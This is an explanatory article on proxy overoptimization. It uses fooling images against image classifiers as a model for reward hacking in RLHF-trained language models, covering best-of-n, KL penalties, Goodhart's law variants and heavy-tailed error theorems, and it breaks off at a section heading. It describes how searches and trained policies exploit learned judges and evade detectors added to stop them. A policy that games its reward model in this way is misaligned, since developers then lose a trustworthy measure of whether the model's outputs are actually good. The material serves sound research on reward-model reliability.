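# Optimizing inputs against a learned classifier as a model of proxy overoptimization

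## What does it mean to optimize against a learned judge?

Optimizing against a learned judge means searching for whatever a trained model scores highest. The judge may be a network that classifies the objects in photographs, or one that predicts which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Developers use its score because what they want, such as a good picture of a lion or a helpful answer, is hard to measure directly.

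Suppose a program starts with an image of random noise and repeatedly changes some of the pixels, keeping each change only if it raises an image classifier's score for "lion". After thousands of rounds, the classifier labels the image a lion with near certainty, but the image still looks like random noise to a person. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced pictures of this kind in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and named them fooling images. People cannot recognize anything in a fooling image, but a classifier assigns it to a class with high confidence.

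### How a classifier arrives at its confidence

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels is a list of 196,608 numbers, three for each pixel. The classifier puts this list through several layers of arithmetic and ends with one score per class. The network in the lion example has 1,000 classes, because its developers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs sorted into that many categories. The scores can be any numbers at all. A last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

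$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score for class $i$. Suppose there were only three classes, and the scores were 5 for lion, 2 for library and 1 for starfish. The softmax would give lion about 94% and leave the rest to the other two. With a lion score of 10 the figure would be 99.95%. The classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its top class.

Because the probabilities always add up to one, a classifier of this sort cannot output "none of these". Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between scores matter. A confidence of 99.99% across 1,000 classes therefore means only that one score is far above the others (by about 16 points, if the others are equal), whether or not the image looks like a photograph. The network estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given image $x$. Nguyen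 and colleagues point out that it does not estimate $p(x)$, the probability of encountering such an image in the first place. A low $p(x)$ would mark static as unfamiliar.

That number is missing because of how the network is trained. The training program goes through 1.3 million labelled photographs and adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the correct label. It never uses static or any other image from outside the collection. The network still returns an answer for static because its arithmetic works on any list of numbers of the right length, but that answer is a by-product of weights chosen for photographs.

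### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Chatbot answers do not come with correct labels, so developers usually show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A reward model is a network that learns from these choices to give any response a numerical score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small layer that outputs the score.

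To get from choices to scores, they use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of 2 means that people should pick the higher-scoring response about 88% of the time. For each pair, training reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

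where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the response that people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected and $r$ the score. In words, the loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong. A gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13.

This is a softmax with two options, so adding a constant to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, as it does for the classifier. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the rewards of other responses. The method also applies beyond text, and *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents the same loss for image generators, with images in place of responses.

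Like the classifier, the reward model depends on its training examples. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) writes the full loss as an average over the data set of compared pairs. A response unlike any in that data set adds nothing to the average, yet the reward model will still score it. Testing on held-out pairs does little to check such scores if those pairs come from the same source as the training data, as they usually do.

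### The four parts of every case

The *judge* supplies the proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people want. The *true objective* is what they want, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the fooling-image work, Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that their search would produce pictures people could recognize and name, so that was the true objective.

The *search* is whatever procedure pushes the score up, even if it doesn't find the highest score possible. This follows Skalse, Howe and colleagues, who in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* use "optimising" for any process that yields a sequence of candidates and tends to move towards higher-scoring ones. (Reward hacking means raising the reward by a route its designers did not want.) The *reference distribution* is the range of outputs that the search starts from or stays near, together with how likely each output is.

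| Case | Judge | Search | Reference distribution | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image | Image classifier | Mutation and selection, or gradient ascent on the pixels | Random noise, or the average training image | A picture that people would call a lion |
| Picking a chatbot's best answer | Reward model | Best-of-n | The chatbot's ordinary answers | An answer that people would prefer |
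| Training a chatbot on preferences | Reward model | Reinforcement learning | The chatbot before this training | An answer that people would prefer |
| Training an image generator on preferences | Reward model for images | Reinforcement learning | The generator before this training | A picture that people would prefer |

The most obvious difference between these cases is in the fourth column. The search for a lion starts from noise, which the classifier never saw in training, while a chatbot's search starts from fluent text, which is much closer to the text people compared to produce the reward model's training data. How much we can learn about chatbots from fooling images depends a good deal on whether that difference persists through a long search.

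### Three ways to search

*Best-of-n* is the simplest method. A generator produces n candidates, the judge scores each one, and the program keeps the candidate with the highest score. The generator does not change. With n = 1 there is no optimization, and the optimization pressure on the judge grows with n.

*Gradient ascent on the input* uses the judge's internal workings. The program holds the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the image, the reverse of training. It calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the lion probability, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise and continued until confidence reached 99.99%. Their evolutionary searches made random changes and kept the successful ones, which requires the judge's scores but not its gradients.

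*Reinforcement learning* changes the generator. The model in training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Lambert describes it, this is the last of three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the policy on the reward model's scores. The resulting model behaves differently on every prompt, including prompts that never came up in training.

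### Measuring the distance travelled

Comparing one search with another requires some measure of how far each has gone. For methods that change which responses come out, the standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new distribution $\pi$ and the reference distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

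KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If the new policy always gives one particular answer, which the reference model would give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Researchers often call it "KL distance", but it isn't a true distance, because swapping the two distributions generally changes the result.

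Best-of-n has a convenient formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use in their experiments:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula holds as long as few candidates are repeats. Ten candidates give 1.4 nats, 1,000 give about 6, and 60,000 give about 10. Going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 takes sixty times the work but adds only about four nats, which is why best-of-n stays fairly close to the starting distribution.

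Reinforcement learning has no such built-in brake, and developers usually add one. *The Flip Side of RLHF* puts the quantity to be maximized in a single line:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \parallel \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is largest when the policy often produces outputs that the reference model would almost never produce. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* applies the same penalty to image generators, with the pretrained generator as the reference.

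KL divergence is better for comparing runs of one method than for comparing different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect on the score. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also note that a policy can drift in ways that raise KL without affecting the reward, and that a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL. When the search produces a single image, there is no new distribution to compare with the original, so researchers count steps or generations instead.

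### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

The worry about optimizing a proxy is older than any of these systems and comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the quantity of money to control inflation. That quantity can be measured in several ways, and each country chose the measure whose past relation to national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were among the measures that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The remark is easiest to find in the reprint of his paper, *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous,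 throwaway line" based on limited observation.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ...", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities. In the lion example, photographs with a high lion score nearly always show lions. This regularity still holds for photographs, but it fails for images found by a search that targets the score.

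Neither wording indicates how much optimization pressure a measure can take, or whether further optimization does damage or merely stops helping. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, allow for both, describing a metric used so heavily that more optimization is "ineffective or harmful". Overoptimization is the harmful case. Gao and colleagues use the word when optimizing too much against a learned judge hinders the true objective. Skalse and colleagues describe a typical training run, in which the proxy reward rises throughout while the true reward rises for a time and then falls. To support a claim of overoptimization, a researcher therefore has to plot the proxy and a trusted stand-in for the true objective against the same measure of optimization pressure, and find where they diverge.

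Overoptimization can be confused with overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert separates the two because an overoptimized policy does earn more reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the reward doesn't quite measure the right thing. Gao and colleagues instead count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy. On either view, a policy can pass every test of generalization that uses the reward model's scores and still be getting worse at the intended task.

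By this standard, the search that ends in static is an unusual case. Neither the starting noise nor the final image looks like a lion, so the true objective stays at zero while the classifier's confidence rises to near certainty. Confidence has plainly failed as a target, but the true objective did not first improve and then decline.

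## What happens when search runs against an image classifier?

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images of all 1,000 classes in their photograph classifier, including the lion, and did the same with a second network that classifies handwritten digits. All three of their methods for producing the images yielded fooling images, although the effort required varied a great deal.

### The networks and the search

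The photograph classifier was AlexNet, a well-known 2012 design. Its first guess among the 1,000 classes was wrong 42.6% of the time. The digit reader, LeNet, was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and had an error rate of 0.94%.

Most of the searches used an evolutionary algorithm, MAP-Elites. It keeps an archive with one slot per class, and each slot holds the image that has scored highest for that class so far. The score is based only on the network's confidence. In every round the program picks an image from the archive at random, alters it at random and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the current one in any slot where it scores higher, so an altered copy of the best image for one class can become the best image for another.

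The effect of a random mutation depends on how the program stores an image. The direct encoding stores the pixel values themselves, which begin as noise, and a mutation changes some of them. The indirect encoding stores a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position. If the CPPN passes the horizontal coordinate through a bell curve, the left half of the picture mirrors the right, because the curve is symmetric about its centre. Passing the vertical coordinate through a sine wave produces bands that repeat from top to bottom. Evolution starts with very simple CPPNs and adds nodes over time. One mutation to a CPPN can change a whole region of the picture, and the resulting images tend to have the symmetry and repetition of natural and manufactured objects.

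The third way was gradient ascent on the pixels, with no evolution at all.

### How confident the networks became

LeNet took almost no effort to fool. Within 50 generations of raw-pixel evolution, every run had unrecognizable images for all ten digits at 99.99% confidence or more. With CPPNs, a few generations were enough to reach that level. AlexNet took longer:

| Network | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
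|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Evolved, raw pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | Evolved, CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Evolved, raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | Evolved, CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs, all | – | 60.3% |
| AlexNet | Real photographs, correctly labelled | – | 86.7% |

The median CPPN image got about the same confidence score as the median photograph that AlexNet labelled correctly, so anyone monitoring only confidence would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

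The 21.59% figure probably reflects a weak search rather than AlexNet's ability to cope with static. Even this search found images that scored 99% or more for 45 classes. Its mutation rate started at 10% of the numbers and halved every 1,000 generations, so by generation 10,000 a mutation altered only about 19 of an image's 196,608 numbers. Gradient ascent also works on raw pixels, but it calculates which changes will raise the score, and it reached 99.99% on AlexNet with images that were still mostly unrecognizable. High-scoring images therefore existed, but evolution was slow to find them. A judge that looks safe after a weak search may still fail under a stronger one.

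A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how hard it was to fool. LeNet made far fewer errors than AlexNet but was much easier to fool, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that its small training set was the reason. They also noticed that CPPN images got their lowest confidence scores for dogs and cats, which take up an unusually large share of ImageNet's classes. They offered two explanations, which could both be true. AlexNet was trained on more pictures of these animals, which may have made it harder to fool about them. The softmax may also have made high scores harder to reach, because an image gets high confidence for one breed of spaniel only if it scores low for every similar breed, and such an image is hard to find.

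### What the images contain

Someone who knows the label of a CPPN image can often work out what raised its score. The "starfish" image has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the "baseball" image has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. These features are discriminative, meaning that they set a class apart from the others, and the search could raise the score without producing the rest of the object.

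Many of the images repeat one element. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues tested whether it raised the classifier's confidence by removing some of the copies by hand. In many images the confidence dropped a little, so the extra copies had been raising the score. An earlier gradient-ascent experiment had also produced images covered in fox ears. Real photographs rarely contain many pairs of fox ears, so a network that had learned how a whole fox fits together should have become less confident. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that such networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features and miss the overall structure of objects.

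Separate runs found different patterns for the same class, while within a run closely related classes shared a pattern. One image type scored well for three kinds of lizard, another for three kinds of toy dog. Each class therefore has many unrelated images that score highly for no good reason, which makes it hard to remove them one at a time. (Retraining on fooling images made new ones harder to find for AlexNet but gave LeNet no lasting protection.)

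The images failed on recognizability but did well by another standard. A selection of them won an award at a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions.

### The same pictures with people as the judge

CPPNs can draw recognizable objects, as the website PicBreeder had already shown. Visitors picked their favorites from a set of CPPN images as parents of the next generation, and published a picture when it pleased them (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011, *Picbreeder*). Other visitors could continue breeding from published pictures. By 2011 they had published over 7,000 images, including a parrot, an apple, a car and a skull, from more than 140,000 generations of breeding.

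Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these pictures through AlexNet, and its top label was often related to the name the human breeder had chosen. So AlexNet's labels largely matched people's for CPPN images that people had selected, but not for those selected by AlexNet's own score. PicBreeder also gave them reason to hope that their own search would produce recognizable images.

PicBreeder is an imperfect control experiment, though, because it differed from the AlexNet search not only in the judge but also in having no fixed target. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) write that the vast majority of possible CPPN images are "uninterpretable blobs", and credit the users' success to following whatever looked interesting. For example, a user whose egg began to look like a teapot could switch to breeding teapots.

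Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took pictures that PicBreeder users had already bred and made each one a fixed target for the same algorithm and encoding. The program now kept whichever images most resembled the target. It never reached the more complex pictures, and it reached the simpler ones only with needlessly large CPPNs. Users had reached the skull in 74 generations through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and selecting for resemblance to a skull does not favor such images.

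People told to breed a lion might therefore have failed as well. MAP-Elites eases this difficulty, since an image can move from one of its 1,000 targets to another, but probably doesn't remove it. However, the images from Woolley and Stanley's program did not match their target, whereas the search against AlexNet reached the high confidence it was optimizing for. A fixed target may explain why no lion appeared, but it can't explain a confidence of 99%.

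In a better-controlled swap, described in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt PicBreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. The models were told to evolve pictures of familiar objects. They chose among 15 images at a time for 20 generations and could build on one another's published work. The results depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro bred a fair number of recognizable pictures, although the archive filled with near-copies. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, did worse and kept producing mushroom-like shapes. Two smaller open models from the Qwen3-VL family produced only fine-grained noise.

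Even with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the search sometimes produced noise. When Earle and colleagues gave the model 1,000 different personalities to act out (one was "searching for the visual equivalent of a wailing siren"), uninterpretable patterns made up 10–20% of the archive. They compare these patterns to adversarial attacks and cite the 2014 fooling images. They also measured each archive's variety by having Gemini caption every picture and comparing the captions. The archive with the noise scored 0.734, the highest of any setting and about the same as the human archive's 0.730. This metric relied on the same model that had let the noise into the archive, and it counted the noise as variety.

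### Do other networks make the same errors?

A fooling image might exploit a quirk of one network's training, or something that any network would learn from the same photographs. To test which, Nguyen and colleagues trained a second AlexNet that differed only in its random starting weights, evolved CPPN images against each network, and showed them to the other. The two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images. With 1,000 classes, random guesses would agree about 0.1% of the time.

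The extreme confidence carried over much less well. Only 6.1% of the images scored 99% or more on both twins, and when the twins agreed on a label, the one that had guided the search was nearly always more confident. Among the digit readers, by contrast, twins agreed on 46.0% of labels, and 27.3% of images scored 99% or more on both.

Networks of different designs agreed less often. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are still far above chance, so some of what the search exploits comes from the photographs and the task, and some from the particular design and starting weights. A second network would have disagreed with about four in five of these labels, which makes it a useful check as long as the search isn't also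 optimizing against it. Evolving images against the average of three networks still produced fooling images.

### Why this is such a clean case

The classifier stays fixed during each search, so any rise in its confidence comes from changes to the image. A researcher can stop the search at any generation and look at the picture. Checking the true objective takes no expertise, because anyone who knows what a lion looks like can see that the picture doesn't show one. By contrast, a reader may need an hour and medical training to check whether a chatbot's answer about a drug is correct.

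Nguyen and colleagues made only partial use of that last advantage. They printed the images for readers to see but reported no experiment with human raters. Someone has since collected human ratings on a small scale, for a related kind of image.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, starts with an image that a network labels correctly and moves it at least a chosen distance away while keeping the label. The program takes gradient steps that keep the network's confidence high, and it pushes the image back out whenever it comes closer to the original than that distance. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, the network kept the correct label every time, at close to 100% confidence. Five volunteers recognized 85% of the originals, 63% of the images at a distance of 5, 37% at 8 and 8% at 16, where they mostly chose "cannot tell". Each recognition rate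 is based on 12 to 40 judgements, so the exact values are rough, but recognition clearly fell as the distance increased.

Unlike in the search for a lion, the true objective here starts high and falls while the proxy stays at its maximum. This only approximates the overoptimization curve, because Borji imposes the distance as a constraint and the proxy score cannot rise further.

### Fooling images in newer models

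AlexNet and LeNet are old, but the newer, better models that researchers have tested directly have the same problem.

Much of the newer work concerns CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP scores how well an image matches a caption, rather than choosing from a fixed list of classes. It turns the image and the caption into two lists of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 would be a perfect match and 0 means unrelated. In practice, a photograph and a fitting caption score only about 0.3.

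Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions at once. Gradient steps on the pixels reduced the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{c \in C} s(x, c)$$

where $s(x,c)$ is CLIP's score for image $x$ and caption $c$, and $C$ is the set of target captions. The minimum forces the search to work on whichever caption currently fits worst. For the titles of ten famous paintings, one unrecognizable image scored about 0.54 on every title, while the paintings themselves scored around 0.3 on their own. Another image, which targeted 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes. Related images, which started from a photograph and stayed fairly close to it, also outscored real photographs on BLIP and SigLIP, two later models of the same kind.

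AlexNet's confidence can't go above 100%, so a fooling image can at best match the score of an excellent photograph. CLIP's score can go higher than real pictures ever score, and search found images in that higher range. A suspiciously high score could serve as a warning, at least until someone designs a search that keeps scores below the warning threshold.

Patching the model helped only until the search was run again. Freiberger and colleagues shifted CLIP's internal representations of images and captions towards each other, and the image that had beaten 99.92% of photographs now beat only 3.2%. They then ran a new search against the patched model and got an image that beat 63.2%. Borji saw the same pattern with a detector that compares a network's internal features with those of normal images. It flagged all the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures until Borji added the detector's measure to the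 search objective, and then it flagged none. Two detectors based on the network's outputs had never flagged any. Confidence also stayed high on ResNet-152, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, though there Borji used CLIP in place of human volunteers.

An optimized image can look normal. *FoCLIP* (2025) raised CLIP scores by 27.3% on average while preserving the images' visual quality. Converting the optimized images to greyscale cut their scores by 63.2%, compared with 8.5% for the originals, so much of the score seems to have depended on colour details that add little for a human viewer.

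None of these studies ran a gradient search against the strongest models of 2026, whose weights are private. The closest evidence comes from the PicBreeder experiment with Gemini and from images that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built in 2024 to fool several proprietary models, including the versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini available then.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show that a change to the search can matter as much as a change of judge. When they optimized pixels directly against CLIP, they got the usual noise with a near-perfect match. They then described the same image as a sum of layers:

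$$I = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \mathrm{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Each $P_r$ is an $r$ by $r$ pixel image, from a single pixel up to 224 by 224. The program stretches each one to full size and adds them together, and the tanh keeps the result within the range of valid colours. The search adjusts all the layers at once, while the program randomly shifts the image and adds a little noise so that a pattern that works only in one exact position is not rewarded. After 100 steps, the result was a recognizable volcano or a view of Cambridge on a winter night.

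The layered description rules out almost no images, because the finest layer alone could still produce the old noise. But it changes which images the search reaches first, because a small change to a coarse layer alters a large area of the picture. Nguyen and colleagues saw a weaker version of this effect in 2014. When they moved the image slightly towards the average photograph at each step of gradient ascent, the results became more recognizable, and average confidence fell only from 99.99% to 98.6%.

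Fort and Whitaker present example pictures but no viewer ratings. They found some CLIP models "particularly bad" at generating pictures this way, for no obvious reason. The search could also still raise its score by writing the caption inside the picture, because CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the right words. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker had to subtract a penalty for resembling the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

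## Why does search find the judge's errors?

A candidate can score highly because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and a search keeps it in either case. Whether the search ends up with good candidates or overrated ones depends on how common the overrated candidates are and how far their scores exceed their merits. With image classifiers, overrated candidates are common and their scores are far too high.

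### Most possible images look nothing like the training data

LeNet, the digit reader, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images. LeNet would assign each of them to one of ten digits, so at least one digit would get $10^{235}$ images or more. The training set has about 6,000 examples of each digit, and almost all the other images look like static.

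Nguyen and colleagues base their main explanation of fooling images on this mismatch. A classifier is a discriminative model, which learns only $p(y \mid x)$. It divides the whole space of possible images into regions, and the region for "lion" can be far larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy. Training sets the boundary between lions and the other things in the photographs, but it puts no outer limit on the lion region. Confidence tends to grow with distance from the boundary, so an image deep inside the region can score close to 100% and still be far from any photograph of a lion.

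High scores are also easy to reach because the space has so many dimensions. Over short distances these networks behave almost linearly, so the effects of many small changes add up. If a slight change to one of an image's 196,608 numbers raises the lion score by 0.0001 points, the same change to all of them raises it by almost 20 points, and a confidence of 99.99% requires a lead of about 16.

A generative model would learn $p(x, y)$, the joint probability of an image and a label, which would also provide the missing $p(x)$. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such a model might be harder to fool, since a low $p(x)$ would be a reason to discount its confidence in a label. They could not test this because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to ImageNet.

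Reward models have the same limitation. They learn which of two responses people prefer, but not how likely anyone is to write either one. In RLHF, the KL penalty partly compensates by discouraging responses that the reference model would rarely give.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can break the relation between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Fooling images result mostly from the extremal mechanism and partly from the regressional one.

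*Regressional Goodhart* occurs whenever the proxy is the goal plus some noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The tallest people will play better than average, but few of them will be among the best players.

The twin AlexNets show this kind of noise. When they agreed on a label, the one that had guided the search was more confident in 96.6% of cases, so part of each score came from chance details of that network's training.

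Noise is only part of the explanation. If it were the only cause, averaging several networks would remove most of the problem. Nguyen and colleagues ran a search against the average of three networks, and after 4,000 generations it had found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Median confidence was 65.2%, compared with 88.11% for a single network after 5,000 generations. Averaging helped, but the three networks (two of which had nearly the same design) shared much of the error. Noise alone would also have produced mediocre images of lions rather than static.

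*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional effects to interpolation and extremal effects to extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply outside the familiar range.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways a proxy can fail when a search moves into a new region, and both apply here. First, the proxy may be a simplification that is accurate only in the range it was fitted to. Fox ears, for example, are a good sign of a fox in photographs, but not in an image that a search has filled with them. Second, a different process may produce the inputs in the new region. People photographing animals often produce pictures of lions, while a program that mutates pixels at random almost never does.

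*Causal Goodhart* requires an intervention. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to favor long answers because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. Optimizing against it produces longer answers that are no more informative. The failure behind fooling images doesn't depend on an intervention, though it can look similar because the search adds a baseball's red stitching without the ball, while in a photograph the stitching is there because the ball is. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection, and a program that only picked the highest-scoring image from an enormous set of random ones would also select static.

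*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may be untrue, the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A search over pixels just maximizes the score, so the adversarial variant applies only if a person uses the images for some purpose, such as getting past a face-recognition camera. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their language-model experiments either, because the models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, but they warned that their results might not extend to models that can.

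### A worked example

A few rare errors are enough to turn a long search from useful to useless. Take a judge that is right about nearly everything. Each candidate's true value comes from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy score equals the true value exactly. The exception is one candidate in 1,000, which is nonsense with a proxy score of 10 and a true value of 0. Genuine candidates essentially never reach 10, so best-of-n returns nonsense whenever there is any among the n candidates. The expected true value of the winner is therefore

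$$\mathbb{E}[V_n] = 0.999^n \, m_n$$

where $0.999^n$ is the chance that none of the candidates is nonsense and $m_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal. For n = 100, this gives 0.905 × 2.51, or about 2.27.

A second judge might have a lot of ordinary noise but no such blind spot. If its score is the true value plus an independent error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, then on average half of any given score is error.

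| n | Rare nonsense: proxy | Rare nonsense: true value | Gaussian error: proxy | Gaussian error: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.22 | 2.27 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 7.51 | 1.19 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

With the first judge, the true value peaks at about 2.28 near n = 130 and then falls sharply, while the proxy keeps rising. A search through 10,000 candidates does no better than picking one at random. With the noisy judge, the winner's true value is always only half its score, but it always rises with more search.

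An ordinary test would favor the wrong judge. On randomly drawn candidates, the first judge's scores have a correlation of 0.95 with the true values, against 0.71 for the noisy judge. A test sample of 500 candidates has a 61% chance of containing no nonsense, in which case the first judge looks perfect. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this situation, in which a proxy correlates with the true reward under some base policy, but optimizing the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy earned. In one of its examples, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic, but a policy optimized for a speed-based proxy did worse than typical human drivers.

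Some people would not apply Goodhart's law to the noisy judge at all. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't fit the usual wording, because the measure never gets worse as a measure. Taller players are still better on average, even among the very tall. This is right about averages but not about correlations. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a goal and an error that are both Gaussian, with the goal varying more than the error. As the selection threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected candidates shrinks to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps growing. They call this benign. (If the error is independent of the goal, as in the table, the same result holds even when the error varies as much as the goal or more.)

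Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item. They state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point, but this is false for some bounded rewards. Suppose that answers between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and those in the top 0.1% are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The expected true reward then climbs to 0.61 at n = 3, drops to 0.05 around n = 45 and approaches 1 for very large n. The theorem holds if quality, plotted against the proxy score, has a single peak. A developer who can measure the true reward can then find the best n by increasing n until the expected true reward starts to fall.

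### Large errors and heavy tails

In the example, the first judge fails because its rare errors are enormous. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a general condition. They write the proxy as the sum of the true value $V$ and an error $X$, and ask how fast the probability of a large error shrinks. An error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx} \, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

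Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of very large errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Power laws, which fit the sizes of cities and fortunes, are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Two of their theorems cover selection by a threshold, where only candidates with a proxy score above $t$ survive. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense) and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, the survivors' expected true value falls back to the average for all candidates as $t$ rises, because almost every survivor is an average candidate with a huge error. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the survivors' expected true value grows without limit as $t$ rises.

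When the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while keeping its KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. This holds even if the error and the true value are not independent. Suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$. A policy could behave like the reference model except once in 100,000 responses, when it gives one with an error above a million. The reference model would give such a response once in $10^{18}$ tries. The change raises the average reward by at least 10 but adds only about 0.0003 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two candidates. If the true value is light-tailed, its average hardly changes, so the KL penalty has failed to separate real improvement from error.

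The penalty works much better when the error is light-tailed. If the true value is also light-tailed, is independent of the error, and has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as developers relax the penalty.

These theorems show that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL are more likely to rise together. They also looked for heavy tails in practice by using Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores were roughly normally distributed. The evidence from random strings of tokens was ambiguous. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are also light-tailed.

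### Errors that depend on quality

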